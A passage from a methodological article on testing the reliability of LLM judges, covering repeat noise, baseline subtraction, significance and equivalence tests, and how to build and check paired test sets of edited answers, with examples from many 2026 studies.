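Noise also varies greatly between models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 in September 2026. On Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts between runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on the benchmark. The top one, three and five models in Gemini's ranking stayed the same in every run, but the top three or top five in the rankings from the two Sonnet judges (4.5 and 4.6) changed in about half of the comparisons between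 runs.

The likely cause is that cloud servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can affect how the arithmetic is rounded. A tiny rounding difference can then change which of two almost equally probable words the grader produces. Ayyagari did not test this explanation. The servers may also have reused some stored answers, in which case the true noise is higher than the measured noise.

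Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used more repeats than either of these studies. In June 2026, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question, at temperature 1. For each question:

flip rate = 1 − (number of runs with the most common verdict ÷ number of runs)

The average flip rate was 13.6 per cent, but the median was 4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 6 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Verdicts on most questions were nearly unanimous, while eight of the 29 questions had a flip rate above 20 per cent for each judge. The highest rate was 56 per cent, and it could exceed 50 per cent because the judge could also declare a tie. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini.

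This flip rate is not directly comparable with Yorke's 21.2 per cent. If 86 of 100 runs prefer answer A and 14 prefer answer B, the flip rate is 14 per cent, but two runs picked at random disagree 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two answers between runs, so the change in order, rather than noise, probably caused some of the flips.

The same judges also scored each answer on its own 50 times. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points on a 10-point scale. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85 (0.60 × √2), so noise alone can produce a gap of 1.7 points (two standard deviations) between a base item and its edited version. A one-point drop on a single pair is therefore weak evidence that the edit lowered the score. When the difference is averaged over 100 pairs, two standard deviations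 is only about 0.17 points, so an average drop of one point would be clear evidence.

Repeating each judgment also reduces noise. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95 per cent of the time on average. For the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90 per cent took 15 runs. Repetition cannot remove a consistent error, though. *LLM Judges as Raters* found judges that repeated their scores precisely but were consistently too harsh or too lenient.

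### Subtracting the repeat baseline

The repeat baseline is a grader's agreement with itself on identical input. *JudgeSense* uses it to test whether rewording the grader's instructions changes the verdict. In one pair of instructions, for example, the grader has to say whether a statement is "factually correct" or whether it is "accurate". Each item goes to the grader four times, twice with each wording. The calculation is:

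1. Find the share of items that get the same verdict twice under the same wording (repeat agreement).
2. Find the share that get the same verdict under both wordings (agreement across wordings).
3. Subtract repeat agreement from agreement across wordings. A negative result means that rewording changes verdicts more often than repetition does.

These are the results for two judges that rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5:

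| | Claude Sonnet | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | 0.990 | 0.670 |
| Agreement across wordings | 0.828 | 0.616 |
| Difference | −0.162 | −0.054 |

Claude Sonnet almost always gave a summary the same score when the instructions were unchanged, so nearly all of its changed scores were due to the wording. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a third of the summaries a different score even when the wording stayed the same. With reworded instructions, DeepSeek gave a different score on 38 per cent of summaries and Claude Sonnet on 17 per cent. Rewording reduced DeepSeek's agreement by about a third as much as Claude Sonnet's, but only because DeepSeek's scores already agreed less often under the same wording.

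A simplified example shows why noise shrinks the difference. Suppose two pass-or-fail graders each pass 60 per cent of answers under wording A and 40 per cent under wording B.

| Grader | How it behaves | Repeat agreement | Agreement across wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Always passes the same 60 of 100 answers under A, and 40 of those 60 under B | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
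| Noisy | Passes every answer with probability 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.04 |

The wording lowers both pass rates by 20 points, but the measured loss is five times smaller for the noisy grader. In general, if a grader gives verdict k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other, the expected difference for an item is

−½ × Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

Squaring makes many small shifts in probability count for much less than a few complete changes of verdict.

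*JudgeSense* also gives a real example with a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tested first through direct calls and then inside an agent harness. The harness was software that ran the model in batches of 50 items and did not let the tester set the temperature. On coherence, repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684 in the harness, and the corrected measure of loss from rewording fell from 0.206 to 0.124. The corrected measure therefore made Haiku look more stable even though it had become less reliable.

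For this reason, *JudgeSense* does not interpret a result if repeat agreement is below 0.90. This threshold excludes 11 of its 98 combinations of judge and task, including DeepSeek V4 Flash on coherence. It was introduced after a discarded pilot in which a wrong setting had lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hidden the whole effect.

Setting a minimum bar for repeat agreement introduces its own bias, because repeat agreement is part of the difference being measured. Removing judges with low repeat agreement tends to remove small losses. The paper acknowledges that the bar "flatters the largest effect", which is on coherence, where it raises the average loss from 0.158 to 0.181. On relevance, which has the smallest effect, the bar lowers the average loss from 0.039 to 0.034. Rewording lowers agreement on all four tasks with or without the bar.

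Graders can also be noisier under one version of the instructions than another. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, 41.6 per cent of outcomes differed from those under the default instructions. Reruns changed 21.2 per cent of outcomes under the default instructions and 5.6 per cent under the new ones. Subtracting the average of these two rates leaves an effect of 28.2 percentage points. Subtracting only the default rate gives 20.5, and subtracting only the new rate gives 36.0. Averaging is better because the expected result is zero if the change in instructions affects neither the grader's verdicts nor how often they vary.

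The same method works for edited answers. Suppose a grader changes 12 per cent of its verdicts after preserving edits and 10 per cent when it regrades identical input. Its S is 0.88, but the edits account for only about two of the 12 percentage points lost. R includes the same noise. Calculating S + R − 1 removes much of it, but does not show whether a low S comes from noise or from the edits.

### Could the difference be luck?

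A small sample can produce a difference by chance even after the tester has subtracted the baseline. McNemar's test checks for this using only discordant pairs, which are pairs whose two results differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (October 2026) gives an example with two methods and 20 tasks. Both methods succeed on seven tasks and both fail on four. The other nine tasks give discordant pairs, with only the new method succeeding on eight and only the old one on one.

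The 11 tasks with matching results don't show which method is better. If the methods were equally good, the other nine would split like nine tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, is 2 × (9 + 1) ÷ 512, or 0.039. A 7 to 2 split would give 0.18, so one task going the other way would put the result above the usual 0.05 threshold. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (February 2026) warns against treating the paired results as independent, because this overstates the sampling error and can hide real differences.

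When an edit makes answers worse, McNemar's test compares the two kinds of discordant pair, changes from pass to fail and changes from fail to pass, to show whether one is more common. It doesn't measure stability, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Yorke's 56 and 49 changes give a p-value of about 0.56, which is no evidence that either direction is more common, even though a fifth of the outcomes changed. To test whether rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does, the tester can record whether each item's verdict changed on rewording and whether it changed on repetition. McNemar's test then compares the number of items whose verdict changed only on rewording with the number whose verdict changed only on repetition.

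Pairs made from the same base item are not independent evidence. Suppose a test set has five edits of each of 100 answers. If the grader tends to react the same way to all edits of an answer, the 500 pairs may contain little more information than 100 would. For a rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 500 independent pairs but 10 with 100. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that draws base items at random with replacement, keeps all the results for each item together, and recalculates the measure, repeating this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. *JudgeSense* uses 2,000 resamples. It also repeats the analysis by source document, since its 250 relevance items come from only 50 topics, and reaches the same conclusions.

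Models from the same vendor are not independent, because they often share training data and methods. The 25 judges in *JudgeSense* come from eight vendors, one of which supplies seven. Grouping the judges by vendor makes the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. The smallest loss counted as meaningful in the study is 0.02. The loss from rewording is significantly larger than this on all four tasks without grouping, but on only two with grouping.

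A tester should also work out the smallest effect the study could detect. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant result, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. For DeepSeek V4 Flash on coherence, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.116 to 0.008. This implies a standard error of about 0.032 and a smallest detectable effect of about 0.09, well above the measured loss of 0.054. For Claude Sonnet the smallest detectable effect is about 0.07, and its loss of 0.162 is far larger.

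*JudgeSense* calls any result below its smallest detectable effect uninformative, including 36 of the 87 results that meet the 0.90 bar. That is too strict. The paper also counts 68 of the 87 as significant, so it calls at least 17 significant results uninformative. The smallest detectable effect is useful for planning a study, but an observed effect of 2.3 standard errors is still some evidence.

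If 100 graders are tested and none responds to an edit, about five will still appear to respond at the 0.05 level. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one such false alarm. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest. With four tests, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure. The *JudgeSense* tests against a loss of 0.02 gave p-values of 0.0008 for coherence, 0.0076 for factuality, 0.0416 for preference and 0.1055 for relevance. Coherence and factuality pass. Preference would have passed as a single test, but it fails here because its threshold is 0.025.

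Holm's method becomes very strict with dozens of tests. *JudgeSense* instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method for its individual judges, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, here to 10 per cent. This is reasonable for finding graders that deserve a closer look, but less so for rejecting a particular grader.

### Showing that a grader is stable

A tester who finds no significant difference may have tested too few pairs. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (March 2026), a review of statistical practice, points out that a p-value of 0.30 does not show that an effect is absent. To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers must say how large an effect would matter and then show that the data rule out effects of that size.

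Equivalence testing checks whether a difference falls within a chosen margin. Suppose a tester decides that a preserving edit may shift a grader's pass rate by up to two percentage points. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of two points or more and one to rule out an equally large fall. The tester can do this by checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2. Intervals of −1 to +1.5 and −6 to +5 both include zero, so neither shows a significant difference, but only the first establishes equivalence. The second is too wide to show whether the shift is within the margin.

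The tester should choose the limit before seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (October 2026) calculated its limits afterwards and notes that they rule out only effects larger than those limits. One of its comparisons, on 20 items, found no significant effect but could rule out only effects of more than 0.26 standard deviations.

Equivalence can require many pairs. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compares language models with compressed versions of themselves, but the August 2026 formula also applies to pass-or-fail graders. If d is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes and m is the limit, the required number of pairs is

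n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ m²

With a two-point limit, the formula gives 773 pairs for a grader that changes 5 per cent of its verdicts and 3,092 for one that changes 20 per cent. These numbers are meant to give an 80 per cent chance of success when there is no true difference, but the chance is only about 60 per cent because the estimate has to be far enough from both the upper and lower limits. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula corrects this and raises the numbers to 1,071 and 4,283.

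An equivalence test on the pass rate can succeed even when individual verdicts are unstable. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had identical accuracy, and in 128 of them the two models were right on different items. To show that individual verdicts are stable, the tester needs an upper limit on how often they change. If the verdict changes in none of 100 independent pairs, the true rate of change could still be about 3 per cent, because a grader with that rate would show no changes in about one such test in twenty.

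### Increasing the damage step by step

Testers can also make an answer progressively worse and check whether the score keeps falling. This gives more information than a single edit, because random changes in score should not correlate with the amount of damage. Gabriel and colleagues did this in 2020 by adding one, two or three errors to summaries.

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, turned it into a statistical test in March 2026. GPT-5-mini labelled data after they had added increasing amounts of noise, with five runs at each level. They then fitted a straight line:

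accuracy = starting level + slope × amount of noise + random error

A model passes if the slope is significantly below zero. GPT-5-mini passed on all four sets of text, where it had to identify sentiment despite typing errors and missing words. On tables of numbers, it passed on only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 tasks that required predicting a number.

Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that GPT-5-mini relied on shortcuts or memorised associations in the tables it failed on. It may instead have already been guessing on those tables, in which case noise would not have made it less accurate. Its median accuracy on clean data was somewhat lower for those tables (0.618 against 0.691), although the difference was not significant. Some of the 49 passes may also be false alarms. Each table had two chances to pass, one for each kind of noise, so up to about 13 of the 138 could have passed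 by chance.

A straight line can also hide how a grader behaves at individual levels of damage. The slope can be clearly negative even if the grader ignores moderate damage and reacts only to unreadable text, or if its accuracy rises at one of the middle levels. The tester should therefore look at the result for each level as well as the slope.

*DHP Benchmark* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on text damaged to different degrees. It used 100 items from each of six datasets, covering summaries, story endings, answers to questions and translations. For news summaries, which averaged 340 characters, minor damage meant deleting 10 characters at random and major damage meant deleting 50. Other edits added grammatical errors, introduced made-up names or shuffled sentences.

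For each kind of damage, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test checked whether scores fell. This test ranks the score changes by size and compares the ranks of the falls with those of the rises. Ten experts also decided which criterion each edit should affect most, such as fluency or consistency, so that a judge got less credit for lowering the wrong score. Wang and colleagues converted the resulting probability p into a discernment score:

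D = log(p) ÷ log(0.05)

A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.05, and a score of 2 to 0.0025. Most of the judges averaged above 1. But on summaries of scientific articles, every judge except GPT-4 Turbo scored below 1 on at least one kind of damage. Those judges included GPT-3.5 Turbo and models from the Llama 3, Vicuna 1.5, Mistral and Qwen families, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

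The discernment score (D) measures how certain the evidence is, which depends on the number of items as well as on the judge. In a simpler test that only counts rises and falls, D is about 1.2 if 60 of the judge's 100 scores fall and 40 rise. With 240 falls and 160 rises, D is about 3.4, although the judge is no better at noticing damage. D is comparable within the study because each dataset has 100 items, but it is a poor measure of how far a judge lowers its scores.

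DHP also compares each damaged version with the original and does not test whether major damage lowers the score more than minor damage does. A tester can add this check by counting the items on which the original scores highest, the version with minor damage second and the version with major damage lowest. A grader that gave random scores without ties would produce this order on one item in six.

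## How is a paired test set built?

All of these measures assume that the tester knows how the correct score should respond to each edit. If a supposedly harmless edit changes the meaning, a good grader that lowers its score will look unstable. If a supposedly harmful edit does no harm, a good grader that keeps its score will look insensitive. The tester can guard against both errors by working through these steps:

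1. Choose the criterion and the base items.
2. State how the score should respond to each type of edit.
3. Write the edits.
4. Check that each edit changed one thing and nothing else.
5. Have people confirm which way the correct score moves.
6. Add harmless edits as controls, and check them just as carefully.
7. Fix the rules for excluding pairs before collecting any scores.
8. Release a record of how each pair came about.

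### The criterion, the base items and the expected response

People must be able to agree on whether an edit affects the criterion, so a narrow criterion works better than "overall quality". In August 2026, Chen and colleagues used a narrow criterion, whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. They divided overclaiming into scope (how many situations the claim covers) and strength (how firmly it is stated). Changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" widens the scope, and deleting "may" from "may improve" raises the strength. Before running any grader, they listed four types of edit to scope and three to strength.

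The base items must leave room for the edit to have an effect. *Time to REFLECT* (May 2026), which tests judges that assess AI research agents, screens each base item for the fault that the editor will insert, since adding a fault to a text that already has it may change nothing. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, September 2026), a tool that developers can use to test their own judges, applies harmful edits only to answers that can still lose marks.

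MAWILE also requires an expected response for every type of edit, either that the verdict stays the same or that it moves in a stated direction. When the judge compares two answers, the tool uses only harmless edits, because the better answer may still win after an edit makes it slightly worse.

MAWILE's catalogue of harmless edits includes changes to an answer's length and to how confident it sounds, but neither is harmless under every rubric. Under Chen and colleagues' criterion, a change in confidence counts as a changing edit. They had originally included "hedge padding", which adds words such as "may", among their harmless edits, but removed it when they realised that it alters the strength of a claim. In one example audit with MAWILE, the model that planned the test left out the length edit because the rubric rewarded depth.

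### Writing and checking the edits

Language models write most edits, usually under tight constraints. Chen and colleagues prompt the model to make exactly one edit of a named type without changing any fact, number or name. The edit must also preserve the style and keep the length within 10 per cent of the original, so that a grader cannot pass by reacting to length alone. A model from a different family then checks the result. These automatic steps discarded 24.2 per cent of pairs before any person saw them, mostly for breaking the length limit.

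The editing model may also fail to make a text worse when asked. In March 2026, Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o edit records of AI agents at work. Human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records it was supposed to make worse, but only two of the 16 it was supposed to improve. Dev and colleagues mainly blame GPT-4o's safety guardrails. GPT-4o mini's simpler edits to essays and short answers needed no corrections.

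### A worked example

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether an LLM judge is more lenient towards answers that the same model wrote. They needed answers that contained a known error but still read like the model's normal output, so in July 2026 they put the error into the source text, let the model answer from it, and gave the judges the original text.

One paired test set started from GaRAGe, a set of 2,366 questions with source passages. Of these, 1,723 had a validated human answer and met the other selection conditions, and 300 of those were sampled to cover a mix of topics and difficulty levels. One question was how the basketball player Caitlin Clark's debut affected attendance in the WNBA, the American women's league. According to the source, attendance rose by 48 per cent. An editing model changed this figure to 35 per cent and rewrote three passages to match.

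Each edit then had to pass five checks, which a language model carried out with the help of automatic text searches.

| Check | Requirement | In the attendance example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The new value is of the same kind as the old one and fits the grammar | One percentage replaces another |
| Effect on the answer | A faithful answer to the question would change | The answer becomes 35 per cent |
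| Consistency | All the rewritten passages support the new claim | None still supports 48 per cent |
| Leakage | The old value and any wording that reveals it are gone | A reader cannot recover the 48 per cent |
| Contradiction | The original passages contradict the new claim | The original figure is 48 per cent |

Of the 300 edits, 275 passed all five checks. One that failed involved a question about the benefits and risks of the cryptocurrency Ethereum for long-term investors. The editing model had changed how many past upgrades notably affected the price, from two to seventeen. The edit failed three checks, including the one on the answer, because an adequate answer hardly depends on that number.

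GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered all the questions from the altered passages. For the example question, GPT-5.4 answered that attendance had risen 35 per cent. A separate call to GPT-5.4, with access to the edit, recorded whether each answer had adopted the planted claim. Only 53 to 59 per cent of each model's answers had done so. In the rest, the model refused to answer, relied on its own knowledge, reported a conflict between the passages or avoided the point. Producing natural-sounding errors this way therefore wastes many carefully checked edits, because they never lead to an error.

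The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without seeing the edit or the label. On average, they did about equally well on their own model's answers and on the others'. But this compares different answers, and all three judges did worst on Grok's. Selvam and Ghosh therefore compared the judges on the same answer:

difference = matching judge's flag − average of the other two judges' flags

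A flag is 1 if the judge reports an error and 0 otherwise. For answers that adopted the planted claim, the average difference was −0.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.7 to +1.7. If judges overlook errors in their own model's answers, the overall effect is probably small.

The results for single models also depend on how strict each judge is in general. The difference was −3.8 points for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini, which could suggest that Gemini is stricter with its own answers and the other two are more lenient with theirs. But Gemini flags more errors overall, and caught an average of about 6 points more than the other judges in answers written by GPT and Grok. Averaging over the three models cancels out such general differences between judges.

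### When the label and the judge answer different questions

For answers that had avoided the planted claim, the difference was −4.3 points (−6.6 to −2.0). This may mean that judges raise fewer false alarms about their own model's answers, but some verdicts counted as false alarms could be correct, because judges were asked to report any factual error and the label recorded only the planted one.

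One person reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none as false alarms. In two cases the label was wrong, one case was unclear, and in the other 22 the judge had found a genuine error other than the planted one. For example, one question asked how recent changes at the SEC, the American financial regulator, had affected the reporting of leases. GPT's answer avoided the planted claim, but Grok correctly flagged the answer for linking those changes to a rule that the source attributes to a different body, the FASB.

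Although the review found no false alarms in 25 cases, the true share of false alarms could still be about 12 per cent. The review also deliberately included each type of answer, so its proportions do not describe the whole set. It still shows that the original count of false alarms is unusable.

Of the 209 apparent false alarms, 176 involved refusals or answers that reported conflicting sources. The edit itself probably caused many of these errors. If an editing model rewrites some passages and misses others, an answer that reports a conflict is correct about the altered text but wrong about the original, and the label does not cover this error.

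The remedy is to make the label and the judge's task match. The tester can ask the judge only about the planted claim, although this makes the test easier by pointing to the error. Or people can check the answers for any error, which takes much longer. If the judges also graded answers written from the unaltered passages, the tester would see how often they flag errors that nobody planted.

### Who decides that the score should change?

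A deliberately inserted figure of 35 per cent is clearly wrong if the source says 48 per cent. It is harder to judge whether deleting "may" makes a sentence claim too much.

To avoid testing models against themselves, Chen and colleagues had people decide whether one sentence in each pair claimed more than the evidence supports. They also used three separate model families to write the edits, verify them and grade the results. Three annotators each labelled all 478 pairs, with harmless pairs mixed in with the rest, and quoted the words responsible for any overclaim. They saw the two sentences in random order alongside the evidence, without knowing which sentence had been edited or what any model had concluded. The majority label counted, and a type of edit stayed in the test only if the average agreement between two annotators was at least 0.75.

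| Edits | Pairs labelled | Agreement | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider scope (four types) | 144 | 0.90 | 116 |
| Greater strength (three types) | 144 | 0.89 | 130 |
| Format, style or clause order | 98 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 96 |
| Padding | 59 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Elaboration | 33 | 0.40 | 0 |

In total, 246 of 288 changing edits and 96 of 190 preserving edits survived. Almost all the losses among preserving edits came from excluding every padding and elaboration edit. The other three types kept 96 of 98 pairs. The surviving preserving edits therefore cannot show how graders respond to extra length. More than half of them are changes of style.

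High agreement between annotators does not guarantee a usable edit, because they may agree that the edit changed nothing. This happened often with one type of scope edit, which restates a single observation as a general fact. Agreement was 0.85, but annotators confirmed only 26 of the 45 pairs. If the other 19 had stayed in the test, a perfect grader could have reached an R of at most 0.58 on that type.

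In an earlier version of the procedure, an edit was kept only if a verifying model confirmed that it had widened the claim. The model rejected all 12 edits to strength, each time acknowledging the change but classing it as unimportant. Chen and colleagues then recorded the model's verdicts without acting on them. It detected 24.1 per cent of scope edits and 8.8 per cent of strength edits. Filtering by these verdicts would have removed most of the edits that models have difficulty detecting, making every grader look more sensitive than it was.

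### When harmless edits change the meaning

The padding edits were supposed to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim. The editing model added phrases such as "as is often observed" and "as is well known", each of which adds a claim that the evidence may not support. In 67.4 per cent of the 46 pairs in the first batch, most annotators thought that one sentence claimed more than the evidence supports.

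Chen and colleagues revised the prompt three times without solving the problem. They then used a program to reject any sentence containing a phrase from a fixed list, and the share with the problem fell to 10.9 per cent in a new batch of 46. Such a filter catches only the phrases on its list, but unlike the prompt, it catches them every time.

Even so, agreement between the annotators did not improve (it went from 0.60 to 0.57). One annotator thought that describing something more precisely, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", changes what a sentence claims. That annotator saw a change in 32 of the 46 new pairs, and the other two saw almost none. The instructions did not cover the question, and both readings are reasonable, so excluding these edits was better than letting two annotators outvote the third.

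### How much does the editing model matter?

Hassell and colleagues had Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3 each write the same types of edit for the same items. Three judges then scored chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, compared pairs of answers to search questions, and marked solutions to school mathematics problems as right or wrong. Switching the editing model changed the flip rate on harmless edits by an average of 0.5 percentage points and the detection rate on harmful edits by an average of 7.5 points. The study did not use harmful edits on the search questions.

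| Task | Judge | Qwen's harmful edits detected | Kimi's harmful edits detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| Conversations | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.4% | 68.9% |
| Conversations | Gemma 3 4B | 47.4% | 53.0% |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.1% | 54.9% |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.6% | 67.6% |
| Mathematics | Gemma 3 4B | 10.0% | 9.2% |

The judges ranked in the same order whichever model made the edits, but their detection rates can't be compared across the two sets of edits. In mathematics, GPT-5.6 Luna detected a larger share of Kimi's edits than DeepSeek did of Qwen's, even though DeepSeek detected more than Luna on both sets. A developer comparing graders should therefore test them on the same edits.

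Kimi's errors may have been more obvious, or more of Qwen's may have been harmless. Hassell and colleagues relied on another model to validate the edits, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

Harmless edits had a small effect, but they still changed some verdicts. When choosing between search answers, Gemma 3 4B changed between 13.8 and 16.0 per cent of its verdicts after harmless edits, compared with at most 0.4 per cent when the same comparisons were repeated.

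A simple program can also write edits. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether false steps stay false when systems translate mathematical reasoning into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-5.2 wrote one set of false steps. A program made a second set by changing a number, swapping an operator (such as plus for minus) or, if it could do neither, adding or removing a "not".

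Across four specialised translation systems, the share of each outcome differed by an average of 2.5 percentage points between the two sets. On the three harder sources of problems, however, one of the systems, Goedel, turned about 9 to 11 percentage points more of the program's false steps into provable statements. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the program's errors were cruder and so easier for Goedel to detect and correct. Some edits may also have failed to make a step false, since the program can change "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", which is still true.

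### Can a model replace the human check?

Human checking is the slowest step, and in mathematics a model seems able to do much of it. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus checked whether GPT-5.2's 12,784 edits had made the reasoning false, and accepted 97.8 per cent on average. People labelled a sample of 219 edits and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9 per cent. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 had rejected an edit that the person accepted. Removing every rejected edit changed the main results by no more than 0.01. GPT-5.2 was checking its own work, which Chen and colleagues' procedure would not allow, but it was the strictest of the three models.

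Mathematics is a favourable case because a checker can redo the calculation. High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly every edit is good, since a checker that accepted everything would rarely be wrong. The share of bad pairs that the checker finds is more informative.

In November 2026, Tang and Qu measured how well language models check the labels in a paired test set (*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*). Each pair held two sentences that differed in one point of grammar, one of them labelled acceptable. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna chose the more natural sentence in each of 348 English pairs. The models agreed with the human majority about 94 to 95 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but accepting every label would also have given about 95 per cent agreement. Of the 19 pairs whose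 label people had rejected, the models found only 9 to 20 per cent, while a single person found 47 per cent. These rates are imprecise because there were so few such pairs. On a larger French set, the models found 38 to 46 per cent and a single person found 50 per cent.

The checking models' mistakes also made the test easier. On English and French pairs whose labels people supported, ten small open language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower when Gemini had flagged the pair as doubtful than when it had accepted it. Removing every flagged pair raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random had no effect. These pairs tested grammar, not graders, but Chen and colleagues' 12 rejected edits suggest the same risk. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them.

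The results of model checks on paraphrases vary widely. In *Brittlebench* (March 2026), a study of how rewording affects language models, an LLM judge found only five failures among 2,400 edits. In *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making harmless edits, Llama-3.3-70B checked 313 pairs in October 2026. It found the same meaning in every pair with a formatting change, but in only 74 per cent of pairs with word-level changes. The average across all the kinds of edit that should have kept the meaning was 67 per cent.

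A pass rate could be high because the edits are good or because the checker is lax, and one way to tell is to include pairs that ought to fail. Llama rated only 15 per cent of pairs with a deliberate change of content as having the same meaning, so it was not accepting everything. *Brittlebench* tested its human annotators in the same way, by mixing plausible but faulty paraphrases into their work.

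### Exclusion rules and records

Chen and colleagues set the 0.75 limit on annotator agreement before collecting labels, because a tester who has already seen the scores can find a reason to drop pairs on which a favoured grader did badly. They decided that any type of edit below the limit would be dropped entirely. They used plain agreement rather than kappa, which can be misleading when nearly every answer is the same. On changes of style, annotators agreed 97.6 per cent of the time but kappa was only 0.32, so a limit based on kappa would have excluded one of their cleanest types of edit.

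The tester should also decide in advance how large a change in score counts. In the example audit with MAWILE, the developer treated a change of up to one point as stable after a harmless edit, but counted any fall as a success after a harmful one. A fall of half a point would therefore count in the grader's favor in both cases, even if it were only noise. Using the same minimum change for both kinds of edit would avoid this.

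Keeping the excluded pairs lets others check whether the exclusions affected the result. Selvam and Ghosh repeated their analysis with the 25 edits that had failed their checks, and the main difference moved only from −0.5 to −0.7 points. They also released the edits, prompts, check results and verdicts, and a list of the cases the human reviewer had not reached.

A useful record includes which version was edited, the type of edit, which models wrote and checked it, and what each annotator decided. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing how each label arose so that others can test whether a program could guess the labels from surface features. Pairs can inherit this flaw from their source benchmark. Tang and Qu could compare models with panels of one, three and five people only because earlier researchers had published every judge's answer, and they found just three public sets of sentence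 pairs with this information.

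## What goes wrong when the pairs are made from existing benchmarks?

Many testers take their base items from a published benchmark, which supplies questions, answers and often human labels. But the benchmark's layout and labels were made for another purpose, and they can distort a paired test even if every edit is sound. *JudgeSense*, the study of reworded grading instructions, documents this in unusual detail. Its developers withdrew the first version, from April 2026, after review. They then rebuilt the test from real benchmarks but introduced several new faults, which they also described publicly.

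### Invented items, a fixed order and a reversed question

The developers typed the first version's 75 items into the program's code but described them as benchmark items, so nobody could trace the labels to a human decision. Each of the 880 items in the rebuilt version includes the identifier of its source record, and the program stops with an error if it cannot load a source.

In every comparison of two answers, the correct one came first, so a judge that always replied "A" was right every time and never changed its verdict when the wording changed. The flaw showed up as a stability score of exactly 1.000 for most judges on these tasks. The rebuilt version shows each pair in both orders. A judge that always replies "A" still gets a perfect stability score, but its accuracy drops to 50 per cent.

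One wording of the factuality task asked whether a response contained errors and told the judge to answer NO if the response was accurate. The other wordings called for YES in that case. A judge that correctly answered the first wording and one of the others gave opposite answers, and the program counted this as a change of verdict. If one of five wordings is reversed and each item gets two of the five, the reversed wording appears in four of the ten possible pairs, so a perfect judge would seem to change its verdict on 40 per cent of items.

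Every judge had nearly the same flip rate. Judges normally differ, so this similarity probably came from the test. An automatic check now confirms that each answer word means the same thing in every wording of a task.

### An answer key in the file

In the rebuilt version, correct and incorrect answers alternated, and a fixed rotation assigned two of the five wordings to each item. The two patterns stayed synchronized, so the pair of wordings revealed the label.

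Alternating correct and incorrect answers would reproduce the 75–25 imbalance that *JudgeSense* reports for two of its wordings. The ten pairings of wordings 1 to 5 can be listed in order, from 1–2 and 1–3 to 4–5. If correct answers take the odd places in this list and incorrect ones the even places, three of the four pairings with wording 2 go to correct answers, and three of the four with wording 4 go to incorrect ones. A judge that always answered YES would be 75 per cent accurate with wording 2 and 25 per cent with wording 4, so it would seem to depend heavily on the wording.

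The fault did not show in the labels, the source records or the overall statistics. A tester can find this kind of fault by checking whether anything in the file other than the text predicts the label. The developers fixed it by assigning the wordings at random, with the same balance of labels for each pairing.

### Contradictory labels

The preference task uses human votes from MT-Bench. Some answers appeared in several comparisons and received contradictory votes. A judge that reasoned correctly and consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half the items. When good judges all score near the same middling accuracy, a tester should search for identical texts with conflicting labels.

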